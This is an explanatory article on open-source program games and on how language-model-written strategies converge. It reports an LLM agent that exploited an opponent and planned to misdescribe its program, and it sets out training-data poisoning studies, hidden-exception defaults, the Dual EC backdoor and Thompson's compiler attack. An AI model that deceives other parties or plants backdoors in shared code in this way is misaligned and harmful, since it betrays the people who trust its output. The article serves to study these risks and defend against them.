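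Designers can break the tie by choosing the best-known design. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to names that come up more often, so a name that makes up a share p of all mentions takes about log₂(1/p) bits. If a quarter of all mentions are of tit for tat, its name takes 2 bits, while the name of a strategy with one mention in a thousand takes about 10. By this measure the simplest design is also the best known, so a designer who looks for simplicity and one who looks for fame will choose the same design if they have read roughly the same literature.

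Some programs require designers to share more of a publication than others. Two designers who submit CliqueBot must copy the same version of the same file exactly. If each has an 80% chance of leaving the file unchanged, their texts match 64% of the time and each expects 2.28 points. Designers who submit FairBot need to share only the idea.

The difference matters even more when language models write the programs, because a model's wording varies from run to run. If two copies of a model each write a 200-word program and agree on each word with probability 99%, the texts are identical only 13% of the time, even if both express the same idea.

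### Recognising an idea in unfamiliar code

Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can work out a strategy's behaviour from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, models read each of the 239 strategies and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then removed the comments and gave the strategies meaningless names ("masked" code). In a third version, they also replaced function and variable names with random strings ("obfuscated" code). The table shows how often some of the models were right.

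| Model | Plain code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The last three models had instructions to reason step by step. Without those instructions, Mistral Small was right about plain code only 40.2% of the time.

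The models clearly did not depend on names. They may still have recognised well-known strategies by their structure, which obfuscation leaves intact, but that would suit a designer who wants others to recognise a published idea. A more serious limitation is that the models predicted only how a strategy treats CooperateBot. TitForTatBot also judges its opponents by how they treat CooperateBot, and OBot passes that test and then exploits TitForTatBot.

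These models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A newer study, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), replaces code with prose. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or takes all of it. Each player's strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each judged all 81 pairings of nine strategies, and any two of them agreed on 94% to 98% of the decisions. So models from different companies can interpret an idea described in prose in nearly the same way.

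The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it, which is FairBot's rule in plain English. When two Mirrors meet, the rule is satisfied whether both share or both take. Löb's theorem settles the outcome for FairBot, but Mirror's outcome depends on the model that interprets it, and the models chose to share.

Two ideas can be incompatible even when everyone understands them correctly. Glass's Chivalry treats others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator, much like TitForTatBot. Cooperation Coalition takes from unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does, so it and Chivalry take from each other. Glass simulated 2,000 populations with random starting mixtures and strong selection. Cooperation Coalition survived and Chivalry nearly vanished in about 80% of them, and the reverse happened in the rest. The starting shares of these two strategies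 alone predicted the outcome 91% of the time. A publication that makes one idea common early could therefore determine which one lasts.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs for each other to read. Two agents, both running Kimi K2, each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The programs played ten rounds against each other. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. Each run repeated this ten times, and there were ten runs for each pairing.

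The agents had one of three objectives: to maximise their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where it helped. They played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

GPT-4o classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents the most and were the only ones to use feints often, but they did not score much more than their opponents. After the first program, only 9.9% of responses showed no link to what the opponent had written.

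In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler with each rewrite. The agents found that variants of tit for tat worked well, and their programs mostly stopped analysing the opponent's code and responded to the opponent's past moves instead. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complex for most of the run. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that tit for tat appears often in training data, whereas the Coin Game requires new strategies.

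In simulated evolution, a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on all cooperative agents or all deceptive ones, but in the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score always took over. This difference fits the idea that a published strategy helps agents to cooperate, but it could also arise because tit for tat is much easier to program than a good Coin Game strategy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a game with a simple cooperative strategy that nobody has published.

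A smaller experiment comes closer to the problem of designers who cannot talk. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code, even if it was not an exact match. Ten pairs of programs played 20 rounds each and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, much of the agreement may have come from the prompt, which was the same for both copies and suggested cooperating in the first round and using tit for tat if the code analysis was inconclusive.

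*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to improve one player's program while the other player's stays fixed. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it based on the game's payoffs and the results of tests for coding errors. The process alternates between the players. It solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. This method lets players adjust to each other, which designers who submit only one program each cannot do.

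Lin and colleagues came up with the idea of using language models to interpret opponents' code independently of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, whose paper they acknowledge came first. Researchers who read the same literature can evidently arrive at the same design without talking, though one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

### How alike different models are

Designers who rely on language models may choose the same program even when no design is famous, if models generally choose alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports how people and 16 language models answered open-ended questions, such as naming a city. When the aim was to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. Two designers choosing among incompatible programs would expect 2.44 points if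 they matched at the models' rate and 1.62 if they matched at the people's rate. Different models also matched more often than people did, but by a smaller margin.

The models did worse when they had to give different answers. Copies of a model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) likewise found that copies do well in games that reward matching and badly in games where they must differ. Copies of one model would therefore struggle with a pair like Howard's P and Q, which cooperate only if the designers choose differently.

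Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared longer answers by giving 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They used numerical representations of the text to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 for the 25 models they report in detail. Some answers shared whole phrases, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. The cause is unclear, but Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on text that other models generated.

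These scores overstate the agreement because two answers to the same request look similar even when their ideas differ, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs from the original study passed this threshold two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

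Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and counted the ideas in their answers. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Two random single-metaphor answers would both use the river at least 72% of the time, usually in different words. That would be enough agreement for two designers who need the same idea, but it would be of little use if they needed the same text.

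Models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 2,485 pairs of models on a public set of benchmarks. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and being from the same company raised that rate by only about 2 percentage points. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge the same false claims, and they read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, where 0 would mean independent errors.

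Shared errors could lead designers to avoid a good program. Most of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked wrongly thought that FairBot defects against a copy of itself. If models have learned the same mistake, they may all avoid FairBot. None of these studies asked models to choose a program, so we don't yet know how often they would choose the same one.

### Cooperation mechanisms and similarity scores

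*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms for helping selfish players cooperate. Six language models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without each mechanism. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection favoured the more successful models.

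| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | New partners see a player's past games | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation with longer histories | They also see the past games of earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
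| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, every mechanism can support full cooperation, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each, so the scores largely reflect which equilibrium the models find. With mediation and contracts, the players proposed designs and voted for one, so everyone got the same design. Designers who cannot communicate cannot hold such a vote. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that reputation may have done badly partly because players had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the histories.

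A follow-up study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models cooperate when they learn how similar they are, as in Oesterheld and Treutlein's similarity-based programs. The study gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other player got none.

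Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and had switched completely to cooperating by somewhere between 60% and 80%. Many explained their choice with a calculation. If the other player makes the same choice with probability r and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when r is above 1/2.

The other three models responded differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80% and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. A model that cooperates because the score is high will therefore get nothing if its partner is GPT-5.4 mini.

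Where the score came from also had little effect on most of the models' choices. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 generally treated it as meaningless. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

Models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, different models often gave different answers. When the similarity score came from those answers, the models nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points. When the models judged similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores and averaged 1.62. They earned more by cooperating, but a designer could exploit the overestimate with a program that only looks similar.

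### When a common design is a weakness

An exploitable design is a better target when it is popular. If models favoured TitForTatBot as strongly as they favour the river metaphor, and otherwise submitted FairBot, OBot would average about 3.55 points, more than the 3 from cooperating. Published examples can be exploitable, as was the TitForTatBot in the 2013 tournament's announcement.

Even an unexploitable design is safe only if the code is correct. If many designers use the same model, a bug in its version of FairBot could appear in all their programs, and one exploit would work against them all. Models can already find such weaknesses. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent identified the simple rule its opponent always used to choose a coin. It wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next step, and planned to describe the program as a slightly improved version of that rule.

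Private training and individual instructions can also reduce agreement. Ballestero and colleagues found that models matched less often when given different personas, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt made answers more varied. A company that trains its model on private data, or tells it to be original, may therefore lose some of the agreement that public data provides. Designers can guard against this by naming a published design in the prompt. A design that tolerates differences in code will also work however the model words it.

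## Default designs planted to favour their authors

A designer who copies a published program, or asks a language model for one by name, relies on its author. If many designers copy the same program, whoever wrote it can gain by making it favour the author's side. Nobody seems to have documented this in a program game. The closest evidence comes from a tournament, cryptography and experiments on training data, and each only partly resembles the problem.

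### Three ways to profit from a default

Suppose 90% of opponents use a popular default program and the other 10% are programs that its author submitted. Users of the default get 3 from one another. The author can then profit in any of these ways:

- **Open favouritism.** The default always cooperates with the author's programs, which cooperate with it only half the time. Anyone can read these terms in the code.
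- **A hidden exception.** The default behaves like FairBot, except that an obscure line makes it cooperate with any program carrying a certain mark. The author submits a marked program that defects.
- **A known weakness.** The default is TitForTatBot, which makes no exception for anyone. The author knows that OBot exploits it, and submits OBot.

| Default | User's payoff against the author | Author's payoff | User's average |
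|---|---|---|---|
| Honest FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Open favouritism | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.85 |
| Hidden exception | 0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Known weakness | 0 | 4 | 2.7 |

A default design that openly favours its author can persist even when everyone understands the bias. If the author's programs defect against anyone who refuses the unequal terms, a designer who refuses gets 1 from them instead of 1.5. But the author also gets only 1 from that designer, so if enough designers refuse by submitting FairBot, the author does better to offer equal terms.

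A hidden exception benefits its author as long as nobody else knows the mark. A designer who finds the exception can delete it. The clean FairBot still cooperates with other users' programs and gets 1 against the author's program instead of 0, for an average of 2.8. But if the default is a CliqueBot, deleting the exception changes the program's text, and the clean version gets 1 against everybody, so users would do better to keep the default even if they know it is rigged.

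A known weakness is the easiest planted advantage to deny, because honest designers also publish exploitable programs by accident, but it is also the hardest to keep for oneself. If a share s of designers submit OBot and the rest submit TitForTatBot, OBot averages 4 − 3s points and TitForTatBot averages 3 − 3s. Anyone who discovers the weakness therefore gains a point on average by switching to OBot, until no TitForTatBots are left to exploit.

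### The Southampton team

In 2004 and 2005, organisers recreated Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs saw only each other's moves, some moves came out wrong at random, and researchers could enter several programs. A team from the University of Southampton won the noisy contest both times. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, explain how:

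1. Each of the team's programs began with a fixed sequence of moves, which served as a recognition code.
2. Ordinary members that recognised each other cooperated for the rest of the match.
3. When a member recognised the team's leader, it cooperated while the leader defected. The leader got 5 points a round and the member got 0.
4. Members defected against everyone else. The leader played tit for tat against outsiders.

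The University of Southampton (2004) announced the result as a way for agents to "collude, rather than compete". In the team's own tests against 18 other strategies, with one move in ten going wrong, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.22 for the best outsider and 2.10 for plain tit for tat. One of the team's programs won 96% of the tournaments when the leader had four helpers and 48% when it had one.

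The Southampton team entered four groups of 28 programs in 2004, and its winner scored 13% more than the best rival. *New Tack Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a press report, reports only 60 Southampton programs among 223 entries, which would still be over a quarter of the field. In 2005 the organisers allowed each institution at most 20 programs, and many more researchers entered teams. Southampton still won the noisy contest, by 5%. Slany and Kienreich also entered a team of cooperating strategies in both years.

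Eliminating low scorers does not reliably defeat a team whose helpers sacrifice points for their leader. When moves go wrong at random, the helpers gain more from reliable cooperation with each other than they give up for the leader. In one test, Rogers and colleagues repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total score, and a team of three won every time.

The Southampton programs show that a program can score higher by recognising its allies, and that allies can identify themselves with a few ordinary-looking moves. But the team had to write its own helpers, whereas a planted default would turn other designers' programs into helpers without those designers knowing. The team also wanted first place, so it didn't mind what the helpers scored.

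Opponents also couldn't read the helpers' code, but readable code doesn't prevent this kind of collusion when the helpers' owner is willing to collude. After the Manifold contest, Filan realised that the best plan was to submit helpers for one favoured program and bet on that program to win.

### A public standard with a private key

Dual EC is an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers for encryption. The US standards agency NIST published it as a standard in 2006. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its history. The algorithm uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but cryptographers know of no practical way to recover the number from the result.

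The algorithm keeps a secret number s. Leaving aside some discarded bits, each step works as follows:

1. It outputs the first coordinate of sQ.
2. It replaces s with the first coordinate of sP.

Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output, they can recover the point sQ and multiply it by d to get sP, which gives the next secret number and so every later output. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have picked d first and used it to compute one point from the other, and nobody else can tell whether they did.

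In 2004 a NIST employee asked where Q came from. A colleague working on the draft replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected another way of generating Q, and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. The standard let users generate their own points but advised against it, and anyone who did so could not get their product certified.

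Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in 2007. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In 2013 newspapers reported classified NSA memos that appeared to confirm the back door. By then dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, and one from RSA Security used it by default. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

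Dual EC resembles a default with a hidden exception, but its full algorithm was public and only the number d was secret. A cooperative program could have the same kind of flaw if it cooperated with any opponent that proved it had a secret number, because readers would see the exception without knowing who could use it.

The analogy is weaker on how a default becomes popular. Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was measurably biased, so it hardly stood out on merit. It spread through official approval, certification rules and money. The case is better evidence that a default can survive public exposure, as Dual EC did for six years.

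### How much freedom "natural" choices leave

Cryptographers try to avoid suspicion by deriving constants from familiar numbers such as π or e, which they call "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) tested this safeguard by playing a saboteur who wants a weak elliptic curve to become a standard. As a stand-in for a real weakness, they looked for the characters BADA55 in one coefficient, a pattern that appears by chance in about one in 130,000 curves.

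Bernstein and colleagues listed about a million reasonable-sounding procedures for generating a curve. The choices included 17 constants and their reciprocals, ten versions of a hash function (which scrambles its input into a random-looking number), nine ways to include a counter and eight ways to derive one coefficient's input from the other's. Each list is short, but together they allow a very large number of combinations. Several procedures produced the "weak" curve. The one they present starts from the cosine of 1 and is simpler than a procedure behind some real standards. In their experience, people who see only the finished procedure notice just a few of the choices behind it.

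*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the general formula. If a fraction ε of candidates have a flaw, and the author can choose among N independent candidates, the chance that at least one has the flaw is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

which is roughly Nε when Nε is small.

Bernstein and colleagues also examined rules that avoid arbitrary constants by taking the smallest numbers that meet stated conditions. These rules still left 294,912 options, because the author can choose the security level, the size and form of the prime number, the shape of the curve and the order in which to count. Requiring the fastest curve left fewer than 960. The table shows the author's chance of finding a candidate with a flaw that affects one in 100,000.

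| Rule | Defensible versions | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Derive the curve from a natural constant | about 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |
| Take the smallest numbers | 294,912 | 95% |
| Take the fastest curve | under 960 | under 1% |
| One rule with no alternatives | 1 | 0.001% |

An author who announces "the simplest cooperator" has the same kind of freedom, which extends beyond the choice of reference machine. Five languages, four sets of built-in words, three safety conditions, three units of length (characters, tokens or bits) and two tie-breaking rules give 360 definitions of "simplest". If each had a one-in-200 chance of leading to a program with a weakness that only the author understood, the author would have an 84% chance of finding at least one.

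That figure is probably too high, because the formula assumes independent candidates. A different hash function gives an unrelated curve, but the same few programs come out simplest under many definitions of simplicity. If FairBot were simplest under 300 of the 360 definitions, an author could do little to manipulate the choice, and the agreement would be a reason to choose FairBot. A claim of simplicity is therefore much more convincing if it includes results under many definitions, some of them proposed by other people.

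### Source code and what actually runs

Even a program with a flawless text can misbehave if the software that runs it is corrupt. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture from 1984, described this problem for compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a machine. The argument has three steps:

1. Someone alters a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it translates the Unix login program. The login program's source code stays clean.
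2. The same person makes the compiler recognise its own source code too, and add both alterations when translating it. This uses the trick by which a quine reproduces itself.
3. The person then restores the compiler's original source code. The altered compiler translates this clean text into another altered compiler.

Nobody who reads either program's source code will find anything wrong. A later post, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, runs the back door from Thompson's own code. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes the lecture's moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

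In a program game, an altered compiler could turn a sound FairBot into a program that cooperates with the compiler author's DefectBot. The user would get 0 and the compiler's author 4, while everyone else who read the user's source code would see FairBot. Thompson showed that such an attack is possible, but did not show that it is common. If the organisers run every text on one trustworthy interpreter, designers need to trust only that interpreter. But if designers run their own programs, the text each side reads may not match what the other side runs. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome, by Duclaux and colleagues' result about look-alike programs.

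### The cost of influencing a language model

An author could also try to influence which designs language models suggest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents in a model's training data are enough to plant a simple behaviour. The behaviour was to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise.

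The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest models read over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. One hundred documents were too few. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment with a planted switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

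This suggests that seeding a corpus can take little effort, since the number of planted documents needed did not grow with the amount of other text. But producing gibberish is much simpler than recommending one design over another. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing flawed code. A planted design would also have to outweigh everything a model has read about FairBot and tit for tat.

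Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something closer to a planted default. They shifted models' preferences between two named options, such as Boeing and Airbus. The effect was clear in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but after later training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the larger ones kept under 15%. The planted text was a fixed share of the training data, so the study doesn't show that a fixed number of documents would be enough. Neither study asked a model to choose or write a cooperative program.

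### Defences

Fixing the derivation rule in advance reduces the number of candidates an author can choose from. This works only if the author could not privately try many rules before announcing one. A rule that someone else published earlier for another purpose is safer than one the author announces together with its result.

Somebody also has to check that the rule gives the announced result. Brainpool, a German consortium, published a procedure for generating its standard curves from the digits of e. When Bernstein and colleagues ran it, they found that it had not produced any of the standard curves below 512 bits. A procedure that does produce them appeared a few years later, but they found no public mention of the discrepancy. They present this as a surprising failure of checking, not as evidence of sabotage.

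A sound **proof of unexploitability** rules out both hidden exceptions and known weaknesses, because a program with either flaw cooperates with some opponent that defects. This gives designers of cooperative programs an advantage over users of elliptic curves, who can test for published attacks but not for a weakness that only the curve's author knows. Tests are less reliable than proofs because programs can detect when they are being tested. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* leaves open whether any easily tested property rules out both exploitation and failures to recognise a cooperative opponent.

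A proof that a program is unexploitable can reach a false conclusion if it relies on a false axiom. A designer who copies a published FairBot along with its formal system may copy such an axiom, which would make the program exploitable. Even a sound proof of unexploitability doesn't show which cooperative programs the default defects against. An author could add a line to FairBot that makes it defect against a particular rival. The program would remain unexploitable, but whenever the rival met a user of the default, both would get 1 point instead of 3. This helps an author who wants to finish ahead of the rival. Designers can guard against it by also requiring proofs that the default cooperates with a list of well-known cooperators.

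**Independent reimplementation**, or writing the program again from a description of the idea, removes exceptions that exist only in the published code. FairBot's designers, unlike CliqueBot's, can do this without losing compatibility.

Rewriting a program does not help if the flaw is in its design. A faithful new version of TitForTatBot is still vulnerable to OBot. The several implementations of Dual EC all used the same P and Q. Researchers replaced these points with ones whose secret number they knew, and could then break encrypted connections in all four implementations they studied. One of these, a version of the OpenSSL library, had passed certification with a bug that made its self-test fail whenever Dual EC was switched on. The researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack this version, and Bernstein and colleagues guess that nobody had ever used its Dual EC code.

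Reimplementation can also expose an altered compiler. An annotation on Thompson's lecture points to a doctoral dissertation that describes rebuilding the suspect compiler from its source code with a second compiler and comparing the results. The second compiler must not contain the same alteration. Similarly, asking two language models to rewrite a default gives less protection than it seems to if both learned the design and its flaw from the same documents.
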